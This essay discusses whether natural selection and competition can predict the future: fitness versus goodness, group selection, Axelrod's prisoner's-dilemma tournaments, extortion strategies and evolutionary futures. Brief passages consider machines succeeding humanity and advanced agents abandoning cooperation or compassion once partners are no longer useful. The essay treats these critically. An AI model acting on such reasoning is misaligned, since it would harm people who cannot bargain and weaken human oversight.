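Selection accumulates improvements only in leaving descendants under local conditions. A forecaster who projects one of its trends into the future needs to know what causes the trend and show that the cause will persist. Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, accepts this requirement from the philosopher Karl Popper, even though he argues that selection drives life towards larger cooperative units. A forecaster who expects minds to keep getting smarter should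 therefore be able to say what will keep favouring intelligence. Predicting that the future will be good also requires explaining why the favoured traits will be good ones.

### From "fitter" to "better"

Social Darwinism is a label, mostly used by critics, for justifying racism, imperialism or indifference to the poor by appealing to evolution. Wright reconstructs its reasoning roughly as follows. Survival of the fittest means that the strong prosper at the expense of the weak. Natural selection must be God's method of creation, because it produced beings as magnificent as us. So God must approve of how it works. The argument depends on the belief in progress, because without it there would be no reason to see selection as God's work.

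People often blame Herbert Spencer for these inferences, which London Review of Books' *Nonzero* calls somewhat unfair. Spencer opposed state relief for the poor, but he approved of private charity and condemned imperial conquest. He did believe that more evolved conduct was better conduct.

Huxley argued against inferring "good" from "fit" in his Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). He thought the word "fittest" misled people because it sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He also pointed out that evolution had produced cruel impulses as well as kind ones, so a murderer follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. Evolution might explain how people came to have both kinds of impulse, but he thought it gave them no reason to prefer one over the other. Huxley concluded that ethical progress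 depends on fighting what he called the "cosmic process" rather than imitating it.

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued against Spencer in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "good" can't simply mean "more evolved". Someone who knows that a way of life is more evolved can still sensibly wonder whether it is good, whereas someone who knows that a man is unmarried can't sensibly wonder whether he is a bachelor. Moore allowed that Spencer might have meant something weaker, that evolution tends to produce what is good on other grounds, such as pleasure. Spencer would then have needed to give evidence for that tendency.

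Many philosophers now doubt that Moore's test proves as much as he thought. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it turned out to be, so goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property. But fitness is a very poor candidate. In Bostrom's example, if a plague killed every mammal on Earth, the pathogen would have proved fitter than the mammals, and hardly anyone would call that a good result. Bostrom suspects that few people would openly defend inferring "good" from "fit", but that the inference survives as a vague deference to the natural order.

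Some writers welcome the idea that machines will succeed humanity, partly on evolutionary grounds. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines our "mind children" in 1988. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that people should prepare for the handover and need not fear it.

The best argument for this position is that machines that grew out of human culture might be our descendants in every way that matters. Every generation gives way to successors who differ from it, and most parents hope their children will surpass them. If the machines understood more and felt more deeply than we do, objecting that they weren't made of flesh would look like prejudice. This argument doesn't treat fitness as goodness. Bostrom agrees with much of it, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

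Suppose two kinds of machine would outcompete humanity equally well, but one kind is conscious, curious and affectionate towards its own kind, while the other experiences nothing at all. Most people who find the argument attractive would welcome only the conscious machines. Their reason is the machines' consciousness and affection, and the prediction that the machines will win adds nothing to it unless winning is good evidence of those qualities, which is the Panglossian view again. Inevitability isn't a reason to welcome an outcome either, since death is inevitable and not everyone looks forward to it. The comparison with children also leaves out the people alive during the handover, who might lose homes and resources they still need to the machines.

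Stewart, who doesn't want machines to replace people, avoids the jump from "fit" to "good". He argues that if humanity wants above all to survive, it has to make the changes that selection will favour, just as a person who wants above all to live has to avoid poison. This is reasonable advice about means, provided that his forecast of what selection will favour is right. But it can't show that survival is worth any sacrifice, since humanity could follow the advice and survive by giving up everything else it cared about.

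### The good of the species

In his sentence about perfection, Darwin wrote about the good of "each being". Many biologists in the first half of the twentieth century wrote instead about the good of the species, usually without explaining how selection would promote it.

Vero Wynne-Edwards, a zoologist at the University of Aberdeen, tried to explain in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962) why animals often breed less than they could and seldom strip their food supply bare. He proposed that they hold back for the benefit of the group. He thought displays such as the massed evening flights of starlings let the birds gauge their numbers and breed less when there were too many. Groups that bred without restraint would have run out of food and died out, leaving more room for restrained groups.

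The American biologist George C. Williams replied in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He worried mainly about what happens inside a restrained group. Suppose that in a colony of 1,000 birds, 990 leave two chicks each and ten leave three, and that chicks take after their parents. The ratio of unrestrained to restrained birds grows by half every generation. The unrestrained birds are a majority after twelve generations and 99% of the colony after 23. They may well ruin the food supply, but a famine that kills both kinds at the same rate doesn't restore the restrained birds' share. Whole groups would have to die out and be replaced very quickly to offset the spread of unrestrained birds within them.

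Much of the apparent restraint doesn't need a group-level explanation. The ornithologist David Lack argued that birds lay the number of eggs that gives them the most surviving young. A bird that lays four eggs and raises three chicks does better than one that lays seven and can feed only two. Williams made a similar point about deer. Deer are fast because wolves ate the slower ones. The herd's speed may help it escape from wolves, but it is a by-product of selection among individuals.

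Sex ratios are a good test of whether selection maximizes a species' growth. One male can father many offspring, so a species would usually grow faster if most of its members were female. Yet most animals produce roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher explained why in 1930. If a population has 100 females and ten males, the average male has ten times as many offspring as the average female, because every offspring has one mother and one father. Parents who produce more sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and sons will become more common until the advantage disappears.

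Selection between groups can still work under special conditions, which matter a great deal for the evolution of cooperation, but it doesn't happen whenever it would be useful. A forecaster who assumes it does may reason that a civilisation will evolve restraint because it needs restraint to survive. Stewart is optimistic about cooperation, but he doesn't think selection will produce a cooperative world order on Earth. Only one global organisation can exist at a time, so selection would have no population of them to act on. He thinks people would have to build a cooperative world order on purpose.

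### What organisms want

Biologists' shorthand that an organism's goal is to spread its genes, though often convenient, leads to bad predictions when people take it literally. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size, even after the cuckoo has pushed all the warbler's eggs out of the nest. The warbler would stop if its goal were to spread its genes. It keeps going because it has a disposition to feed gaping mouths in its nest, which worked well enough for its ancestors. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote in 1992 that organisms are best thought of as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness.

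Humans are a better test than warblers because they can understand what fitness is and could adopt it as a goal. Very few do, which is why men aren't eager to donate to sperm banks. Bostrom notes that welfare programmes in rich countries would keep any number of children alive, but couples often have far fewer children than they could support themselves. Contraception is perhaps the clearest case, because people who use it still want sex but prevent the pregnancies that made this desire useful to their ancestors' fitness. For most of human history, wanting sex and loving the babies that followed was enough to produce descendants, so nobody needed to want descendants as such.

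In a 2012 study of several generations of Swedish families, Anna Goodman and colleagues found that smaller families had better-off descendants, but fewer of them. This is evidence against one possible defence of the literal reading, that parents with small families might end up with more grandchildren because they invest more in each child.

Selection explains why organisms have the dispositions they have, and in surroundings like those of their ancestors, they often behave as if they were maximising fitness. When the surroundings change, their behaviour can very quickly stop promoting fitness. So knowing that selection shaped some future being wouldn't tell us that it wanted to multiply. But we also can't assume that nobody ever will. Bostrom thinks some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, and selection would spread a taste for copying.

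### The best variant, and soon

In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould (1995) recalls a paper he wrote with Lewontin for a 1978 Royal Society meeting, which criticized the habit of assuming that selection has made nearly every feature of an organism as good as it can be. They didn't doubt that selection builds hands and feet that work well. But some features are by-products, such as the brain's capacity for reading, which our ancestors had long before writing existed.

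Even a useful new variant usually disappears. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a variant with a 1% advantage that starts as a single copy has about a 2% chance of spreading. He assumed a large population of steady size, in which each carrier leaves a random number of copies, averaging 1 + s, where s is the advantage. With s = 0.01, the chance that the first carrier leaves no copies is e^(−1.01), or about 36%, and each of the few copies it may leave faces a similar risk.

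To find the chance p that the variant escapes for good, note that it dies out only if every copy's own line of descent dies out. For random numbers of this kind (a Poisson distribution), that gives

1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p).

When s and p are small, p is approximately 2s, so a variant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of succeeding. A variant with a 10% advantage still fails more than four times out of five.

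The same useful variant may arise many times. If it arises 50 separate times, the chance that it succeeds at least once is nearly two in three. Starting with more copies also helps. A variant that begins with 100 carriers has about an 86% chance of spreading, because it fails only if all 100 lines fail. This probably matters for firms and technologies, where a wealthy backer can launch a thousand copies of a design at once and largely avoid the risk of chance loss that Haldane described.

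An advantageous variant takes time to spread. In a population of a million, a variant that gains on the rest by 1% per generation needs about 1,400 generations to go from one copy to half the population. For humans, that is around 35,000 years. For digital minds that copied themselves daily, it would be less than four years. Whether an advantage matters to a forecast can therefore depend on the length of a generation.

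Selection can also get stuck on a local optimum, a design that no small change would improve, even though some quite different design would be better. Suppose a creature would gain 10% in fitness from two changes together but lose 5% from either one alone. Selection removes each change as it appears, so the two may never occur together except through drift or a rare double mutation. The American Scholar's *Accidental Elegance* adds that selection can only modify inherited body plans, some of which are harder to change than others.

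Life has left most shapes untried. In *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026) compared outlines of 839 living species with 15,389 artificial shapes and found that the living ones occupied only about 0.04% of the range. They attribute this to limits of physics, metabolism and development. The finding suggests that selection works with a narrow set of options. It isn't evidence that better designs have gone unused, since many of the missing shapes might be useless.

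The best design also changes with the environment. Gould's example in Discover is an insect that looks exactly like a leaf, down to the veins, and is at risk if that kind of tree dies out. When conditions fluctuate, a variant with a higher average growth factor can lose to one with a lower average. Suppose good and bad years alternate, and a variant multiplies by 1.5 in good years and by 0.6 in bad ones. Its average growth factor is 1.05, but after one good year and one bad year it has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times its original numbers. A variant with a growth factor of 1.0 every year will replace it.

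These limits count against forecasts that competition will quickly remove everything that isn't useful. Wasteful habits and inefficient institutions can last a very long time, especially when rivals are few or conditions keep changing. The limits are weaker for agents that can plan. Stewart notes that birds and their dinosaur ancestors took many millions of years to evolve flight, whereas people worked out how to fly within a few thousand, because they could test ideas in their heads and pass on what they learned. An engineer can also make two changes at once, even if either one alone would be a disaster.

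## When does selection favour cooperation?

Williams's unrestrained birds took over their colony partly by eating food that the restrained birds had left. Any animal that helps others to its own detriment seems to face the same problem, because those that take the help and give none will leave more offspring. Yet honeybees die stinging intruders, and people give blood to strangers. Biologists have spent about sixty years working out when selection allows such behaviour.

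### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two neighbours can each do the other a favour that costs the giver 1 unit of fitness and is worth 3 to the receiver. They decide separately and will never meet again. Each one's change in fitness is:

| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| Refuses | 3 | 0 |

Each neighbour gets 1 unit more by refusing, whatever the other does, so two neighbours who reason this way both refuse and get 0. Each would have got 2 if neither had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which the police offer each of two prisoners a shorter sentence for betraying the other.

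Selection gives the same result even when individuals don't reason. Suppose 101 individuals meet at random, and 51 help everyone they meet while 50 help nobody. A helper gains 3 × 50/100 − 1 = 0.5 per meeting on average, and a refuser gains 3 × 51/100 = 1.53. Refusers do better than helpers in any mixture, so they take over completely, unlike hawks in the Hawk-Dove game, who lose their advantage as they become common. As refusers spread, the population's average gain falls steadily, from 2 when everyone helps to 0 when nobody does, so selection can make a population worse off.

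This calculation assumes that helpers help everyone and that everyone is equally likely to meet anyone else. Helping can spread if its benefits go to other helpers more often than they would by chance. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, lists five ways this can happen and gives a condition for each, where b is the benefit of a favour and c is its cost.

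| Mechanism | Condition | Meaning of the letters | If b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | r > c/b | r: relatedness of helper and helped | r above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | w: chance that the same two meet again | w above 1/3 |
| Reputation | q > c/b | q: chance of knowing the other's reputation | q above 1/3 |
| Network structure | b/c > k | k: average number of neighbours | fewer than 3 neighbours |
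| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | n: largest group size; m: number of groups | n less than twice m |

### Relatives

In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton published the condition under which selection favours helping relatives. A gene that makes its carrier help a sister can spread even if the carrier has fewer children as a result, because the sister may carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule says that selection favours helping when r × b is greater than c, where r is relatedness, b is the number of extra children the relative has, and c is the number the helper forgoes. Relatedness is the chance that two relatives share a gene through common descent, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If the helper has one fewer child and the relative has three more, selection favours helping a full sibling, since 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, but not a first cousin, since 3 × 1/8 is less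 than 1.

Haldane is supposed to have said in a pub that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. Nowak and Sigmund (2007), in *How Populations Cohere*, point out that the story comes from Maynard Smith, who was fond of entertaining stories, and that Haldane never wrote the idea up. By Hamilton's rule, giving his life for two brothers would only break even, so selection would favour the sacrifice only if it saved at least three.

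An animal doesn't need to know any of this to help its relatives. A reed warbler feeds any chick in its nest, and those chicks are its relatives unless a cuckoo has laid there. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives the more extreme example of sterile worker ants, which pass on shared genes by helping the queen. But living among relatives can reduce the benefit of helping them, because nieces that survive thanks to a helper may take nest sites that its own daughters would have used.

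Kinship can't explain most human cooperation. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* notes that kinship predicts who helps whom but that people's cooperative networks are much broader than their families.

### Repeated meetings

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers explained how selection could favour helping a non-relative if the two will meet again. His examples included small cleaner fish that eat parasites off larger fish. The larger fish could eat the cleaners but usually don't.

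Suppose that after each meeting there is a chance w of another, so that a pair meets 1/(1 − w) times on average. Some players use a rule called tit for tat. They help at the first meeting and then do whatever the other did last time. Two of them help each other at every meeting, for a total gain of (b − c)/(1 − w) each. A player who always refuses gets b from a tit-for-tat player once and nothing afterwards. So refusers can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players if

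(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, a pair meets ten times on average. Against a tit-for-tat player, another tit-for-tat player gains 20 and a refuser gains 3. If w is 0.2, the tit-for-tat player gains 2.5 and the refuser still gains 3, so refusing spreads.

Getting cooperation started is harder. A lone tit-for-tat player among refusers does each of them one favour and gets nothing back. If tit-for-tat players are a share p of the population and w is 0.9, they average 20p − (1 − p) and refusers average 3p, so tit for tat does better when p is above 1/18, about 5.6%. A smaller share would be enough if tit-for-tat players met one another more often than they would by chance.

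Reciprocity also depends on the players not knowing which meeting will be their last. Nobody can punish a refusal to cooperate at the final meeting, so both players should refuse then. If both know this, they also have nothing to lose by refusing at the meeting before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked academics to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. In each round, each program scored 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected (refused to cooperate). If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the program with the highest average score won.

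Axelrod received 14 entries. The winner was the simplest, tit for tat, submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which was also open to readers of computer hobby magazines and drew 63 programs. This time, players didn't know how long each match would last. Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Only Rapoport entered tit for tat, and it won again.

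Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in a match. Over 151 moves, the average length in the second tournament, it loses to a program that always defects by 150 points to 155, because it gives away the first move. But two tit-for-tat players score 453 each, while two constant defectors score only 151 each. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties:

- It never defects first.
- It retaliates.
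- It returns to cooperation when the opponent does.
- It doesn't try to beat its opponent.
- Others can easily work out what it is doing.

A strategy that draws or narrowly loses every match can also succeed in evolution, because fitness depends on the number of descendants rather than victories. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) found that programs that always or mostly defect won the most matches but had poor total scores.

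Nobody could check the second tournament properly for decades, because Axelrod's final program for running it had not survived. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original entries working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. Another 31% went to a program by Otto Borufsen that mostly plays tit for tat but can break out of cycles of retaliation and defects against opponents that seem random or very uncooperative. So tit for tat was the most likely winner of the original tournament, but Borufsen's program could have won it with different random numbers.

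### Mistakes

In Axelrod's tournaments, no program made a move by accident. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other retaliates on the next move, just as the first goes back to cooperating. They then take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. In the long run they average 2.25 points a round, the same as if they chose every move by flipping a coin, instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

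Nowak and Sigmund let programs reproduce according to their scores, with mutation and occasional mistakes in play. Constant defectors took over first. A small cluster of players close to tit for tat then spread through them, but soon gave way to generous tit for tat, which sometimes cooperates even after a defection. Nowak gives 1 − c/b as the fraction of defections it should forgive, where b is what the recipient gains from cooperation and c is what the cooperator gives up. If b = 3 and c = 1, it should forgive two defections in three. Once everyone was generous, players that never retaliated did equally well and became common by drift. Constant defectors then exploited them, and the cycle began again.

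In later simulations, a rule called win-stay, lose-shift often lasted much longer. A player using it repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect on the next move, score 1 each, and then return to cooperating. A player using the rule also keeps exploiting anyone who never retaliates, which stops unconditional cooperators from building up. But a constant defector can exploit it every other round, so the rule is better at maintaining cooperation than at starting it. In these models, cooperation seems able to last a long time but not permanently.

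When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance of error on each move, the share of cooperative moves fell from 75% to 65%. Tit for tat finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. The rerun is slightly unfair to the original entrants, who might have prepared for errors if the rules had included them.

### Extortion

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between its own long-run score and its opponent's, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. This is a new problem for reciprocity, because an extortioner can use it to take a larger share of whatever the two players gain by cooperating.

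In one example, an extortioner playing for Axelrod's points ensures that its average score above 1, the score for mutual defection, is three times its opponent's. It does so by cooperating with a certain probability after each possible result:

- 11/13 if both players cooperated
- 1/2 if only the opponent defected
- 7/26 if only the extortioner defected
- 0 if both defected

An opponent that always cooperates averages 1.91 points a round, while the extortioner averages 3.73. If the opponent always defects in protest, both get 1 point a round. So an opponent that cares only about its own score should cooperate, even though it knows the extortioner is exploiting it. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that tit for tat can be seen as the mildest form of extortion, in which the extortioner takes an equal share.

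Extortion works badly when extortioners meet each other. Neither can have three times the other's surplus unless both surpluses are zero, so each gets 1 point a round. Once extortioners are common, most of their matches are against each other. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) describes a related set of strategies that forgive defectors. In all but the smallest populations, these generous strategies could resist replacement by other strategies and replace any uncooperative strategy of Press and Dyson's kind.

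The exception for very small populations could matter. If only two players exist, an extortioner that scores 3.73 to its opponent's 1.91 outgrows its only rival. Extortion might therefore work better in a contest between two great powers than in a market with thousands of firms.

People don't always resist extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which volunteers played against computer programs. When the games were long and the volunteers knew they were playing against a machine, the extortionate programs outscored the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Unfair treatment probably bothered the volunteers less from a machine than it would have from a person. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that players who refuse to give in can push extortioners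 back towards fairness, but they have to accept lower scores for a while.

### Larger tournaments

Knight and colleagues also tested whether tit for tat would have won against different opponents. Many entrants to the second tournament knew it had won the first and designed programs that would cooperate with it. When one to four newer programs joined the original 63, tit for tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time. But in a field of 272 it finished outside the top 16. Most of the leading programs in that field came from automated training, and they cooperated with one another while exploiting weaker opponents.

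In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) ran 45,686 tournaments, each among strategies drawn at random from a collection of 195. Tit for tat typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking in tournaments like Axelrod's. The trained programs did best, but their designers had trained them against strategies from the same collection, which gave them an advantage. Programs that mostly defect did best when each round had at least a 10% chance of being the last. Under Axelrod's scoring, tit for tat can resist constant defectors whenever the chance of another round is above one half, so defectors were succeeding in games long enough for reciprocity. Presumably many of their opponents didn't retaliate.

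In a 2004 anniversary tournament, a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 programs that could recognise one another by their moves. A few were chosen to win, and the others sacrificed points to raise their scores, which is more like worker ants serving a queen than like tit for tat. Three of the favoured programs took the top three places.

The tournaments support Axelrod's conclusion that, in long games, players who can reward and punish each other often do better by cooperating than by trying to win each encounter. They don't show that any single rule is best.

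### Reputation

People often help someone they will never meet again. They may still benefit if others hear about it and treat them better, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. Suppose helping gives the recipient b and takes c from the helper, and cooperators help everyone except those they know to be refusers. When two cooperators meet, each gains b − c. A refuser gains b only from cooperators who don't know its reputation, so if q is the chance that a cooperator knows, the refuser gains b(1 − q) on average. Cooperators can therefore resist refusers if q is greater than c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators gain 2 from each other. Refusers gain only 1.5 from them if q is a half, but if q is a quarter they gain 2.25 and can spread.

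A society also has to agree on what counts as bad behaviour. If anyone who refuses to help gets a bad reputation, people who turn away a known cheat will get one too, and others may stop helping them. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa analysed 4,096 combinations of rules for judging others and for deciding whom to help, and found only eight that kept cooperation stable. In *Stern-Judging* (2006), Pacheco, Santos and Chalub simulated selection among groups with different norms. The norm that emerged gives people a good reputation for helping someone with a good reputation or refusing to help someone with a bad one, and a bad reputation for doing the opposite.

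Nowak argues that only humans use reputation in its full complexity, because it requires remembering who did what to whom and talking about it. He and Sigmund think reputation probably helped drive the evolution of language and large brains, which is plausible but hard to test. Reputation does explain how people can trade with strangers in online auctions, where buyers can read earlier customers' opinions of the seller.

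### Neighbours and groups

Helpers can also do well without memory or gossip if they live next to other helpers. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) modelled individuals who interact only with their neighbours on a network. They found that selection favours helping if b/c is greater than the number of neighbours. If b/c is 3, helping can spread around a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not across a square grid, where everyone has four.

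This condition applies when effects on fitness are small and the population is much larger than any neighbourhood. It also depends on how individuals replace one another, and applies when an individual dies at random and its neighbours compete for the empty place. If instead the fittest individuals reproduce first and their offspring replace a random neighbour, selection never favours helping, because helpers near the edge of a cluster raise the fitness of the non-helpers who will displace them.

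Group selection can favour helpers even when their share falls within every group. In a simple example, there are two groups of 100, one with 80 helpers and the other with 20. Each member leaves one offspring plus half the fraction of helpers in its group, except that helpers each leave 0.1 fewer.

| | Helpers before | Helpers after | Total after | Helpers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 | 104 | 132 | 80% → 78.8% |
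| Second group | 20 | 20 | 108 | 20% → 18.5% |
| Both groups | 100 | 124 | 240 | 50% → 51.7% |

Helpers become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because the group with more helpers grows faster. But unless groups keep splitting or dying out, refusers will eventually take over both groups, as they did in Williams's colony.

Nowak's condition comes from a model in which a group that outgrows its maximum size sometimes splits in two and another group disappears to make room. With 20 groups of at most ten members, b/c has to exceed 1 + 10/20 = 1.5, so a favour worth three times its cost easily meets the condition. Nowak and Sigmund add to this threshold the average number of migrants that a group accepts during its lifetime, because migration mixes refusers into cooperative groups. With two migrants per group, b/c has to exceed 3.5, which is more than the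 same favour provides.

Biologists still argue over whether this is a separate mechanism, since members of small groups tend to be relatives. Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued in 2010 that kin selection theory was unnecessary for explaining insect societies, and 137 biologists signed a reply defending it. For forecasting, it matters more that both views require the same conditions, which are many small groups and limited mixing between them.

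### Major transitions

Some groups have become so tightly integrated that people no longer think of them as groups. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), Maynard Smith and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry described a series of major transitions, in which units that used to reproduce independently came to reproduce as parts of a larger unit. Self-copying molecules came together in cells, simple cells combined into more complex ones, and complex cells formed animals and plants. Some insects later formed colonies in which most members never breed.

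A larger unit can last only if something limits competition among its parts. An animal's body starts as a single fertilised egg, so all its cells share the same genes except for new mutations. Under Hamilton's rule, a skin cell therefore loses nothing genetically by dying to help the body's sperm or eggs. A slime mould's multicellular body instead forms when food runs out and thousands of separate amoebae crawl together. About a fifth of them die forming a stalk that lifts the others up as spores. Since the amoebae may be unrelated, strains that contribute less than their share to the stalk can gain an advantage over the others.

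Animals also have defences against cells that multiply too much. Damaged cells often self-destruct, immune cells destroy some that don't, and cells in most tissues can't contribute to the next generation however fast they divide.

Cancer develops when these defences fail. A cell with a mutation that makes it divide more often leaves more descendants in the body, and some acquire further mutations that help them evade death or attract a blood supply. This is natural selection among cells, and it favours traits that will kill the animal. Nearly all cancers die with their host, but a few, including one in dogs and one in Tasmanian devils, have spread to new hosts as living cells. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* considers how Nowak's five mechanisms might work inside a tumour, where cells that have stopped cooperating with the body may still cooperate with one another.

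Cancer is much more common in old age, partly because selection has strongly favoured defences that last through an animal's breeding years but only weakly favoured defences that last longer. How well a body suppresses competition among its cells therefore depends on how strongly selection on the whole body has favoured that suppression.

Honeybees police one another more directly. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. A worker's relatedness is 1/2 to her own son, 1/4 to the queen's son, 3/8 to a full sister's son and 1/8 to a half-sister's son. If the queen has mated with ten males, most workers are half-sisters, and a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.15. She would gain by laying her own eggs, but she also gains by eating other workers' eggs and raising the queen's sons instead. Because the workers all police one another,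 laying is rarely worthwhile, and only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

Policing can break down in colonies too. Workers of the Cape honeybee, a South African subspecies, can produce copies of themselves without mating. Since 1990, the descendants of a single worker have spread through colonies of another subspecies, where they breed but do little work, and the colonies collapse.

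Stewart calls such controls "management", which he defines as processes that can reward members who cooperate and suppress those who free-ride. His examples include companies that sack idle employees and governments that punish thieves. He argues that management can make complex cooperation advantageous even among members who care only about themselves. That seems right if the manager benefits when the group does well. A manager who can profit by robbing the group will use the same powers to do so, so the theory also has to explain what controls managers.

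Nowak and Sigmund count human societies as the latest major transition, but a society is a much looser unit than a body. Citizens still have their own children, move between countries and compete for money and office. Growing from a single cell gives an animal's cells the same interests, and a state has no equivalent for its members, though it may suppress theft and murder.

### Cooperation against outsiders

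Group selection favours groups that do better than others, and one way to do better is to defeat them. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles modelled this in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). Members of their simulated groups inherited two traits, which determined whether they were altruistic and whether they were parochial. Altruists left themselves worse off to help their own group. Parochial members were hostile to outsiders, while tolerant members could gain from peaceful dealings with them. Only members who were both parochial and altruistic fought in wars. Groups with more fighters tended to win, and the winners' offspring replaced people in the losing group.

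Under conditions that Choi and Bowles thought likely for people in the late ice age and the millennia just after it, neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders could spread without the other. Tolerant altruists lost out to free-riders in their own group, and selfish people who were hostile to outsiders gave up trade without helping to win wars. Together the traits could spread by causing wars, which groups of parochial altruists, who had both traits, tended to win. The simulated populations spent most of their time either at war frequently, with parochial altruists common, or at peace, with most people tolerant and selfish.

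The model shows how war could have made people more generous to their own side, but not that it did. The result holds only if wars were frequent and deadly enough, which is disputed for prehistory. Kinship and reciprocity can also produce cooperation without war. But selection for cooperation won't necessarily lead to peace, because it may strengthen both loyalty within groups and hostility between them.

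### Those with nothing to offer

Nowak points out that direct reciprocity requires both individuals to be able to provide help. If one has nothing to give, future meetings won't make helping worthwhile for the other, however many there are. Each must also be able to withhold its help. Hens provide farmers with eggs but can't withhold them until they get better treatment, so farmers have no need to reciprocate.

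Other mechanisms protect some of the powerless. Babies have little to give in return, but their parents are closely related to them. People can also improve their reputations by giving to charity or being kind to animals, as long as their neighbours admire it. This protection depends on what powerful observers value, and the recipients can't enforce it. Tomasik expects reciprocity among powerful agents to persist and perhaps intensify under competition, because it helps them succeed, but he thinks compassion for the powerless may not survive. The conditions in Nowak's table seem to support this distinction, because they can explain why strong agents would keep their agreements with one another without giving them any reason to care about a creature that has no relatives among them and nothing to bargain with.

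### From organisms to advanced agents

Direct reciprocity probably applies to advanced agents more easily than the other mechanisms do. It requires them to recognise each other, expect to meet again and have something to withhold. Agents that last for centuries could have a very high chance of meeting again. But an agent that expects to soon be strong enough to do without its partners has less reason to keep cooperating, however long they all survive.

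Kinship depends more on biology, because bodies and families tie relatedness to genes. Selection can favour one program helping another if the second is likely to pass on the same disposition to help. Exact copies would almost certainly share that disposition, so helping could spread among them whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost. But a program would also need a way to recognise its copies and a disposition to help the ones it recognises. The Southampton programs had both only because their designers built them in.

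Reputation relies on identities that are hard to change, because an agent that can return under a new one escapes its bad record. Agents that can inspect each other's code, however, might know whom to trust without relying on reputation. Fast communication could weaken the protection that networks give cooperators, because agents that deal with thousands of others have too many neighbours to meet Nowak's condition. Group selection needs many groups with little mixing, and a few giant firms that hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods don't fit that description well.

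Advanced agents might also cooperate in ways that bees cannot, such as by signing binding contracts before either side can cheat. But they might lack some of the feelings that support cooperation in people. Nowak and Sigmund link much human cooperation to anger at cheats and the warm glow of doing a good deed. These feelings lead people to return a lost wallet or punish a swindler even when they have nothing to gain. An agent that lacked these feelings and judged each case separately would stop helping once it calculated that helping no longer benefited it.

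## Has competition carried history where almost nobody chose to go?

In the prisoner's dilemma, selection can make a whole population worse off without anyone intending it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi asks whether competition could set the course of history in a similar way. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

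"Would have chosen" refers to the actors who were dominant before the competition began. Their successors may be happy with the result, because competition can change what people want. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says that whoever lives in the future will probably think their world is reasonable. An evolutionary future could even be good, since the definition only concerns whether anyone was able to choose it.

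Assadi excludes compromises. If three powers each want a different constitution for the world and settle on a fourth that none of them would have written, they have still chosen it, because it is a deal they would accept. He also excludes competition that people set up on purpose. A country hasn't lost control of its future just because politicians compete for votes there. He sets extinction aside too, although some causes of it, such as nuclear war, would also result from a failure to cooperate.

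### The spread of farming

Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farming feeds more people on the same area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger. When they fought foragers for more land, they tended to win. Over thousands of years foragers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone farmed. People chose to sow another field or clear another wood, but nobody could coordinate on the scale needed to choose between a world of farmers and a world of foragers.

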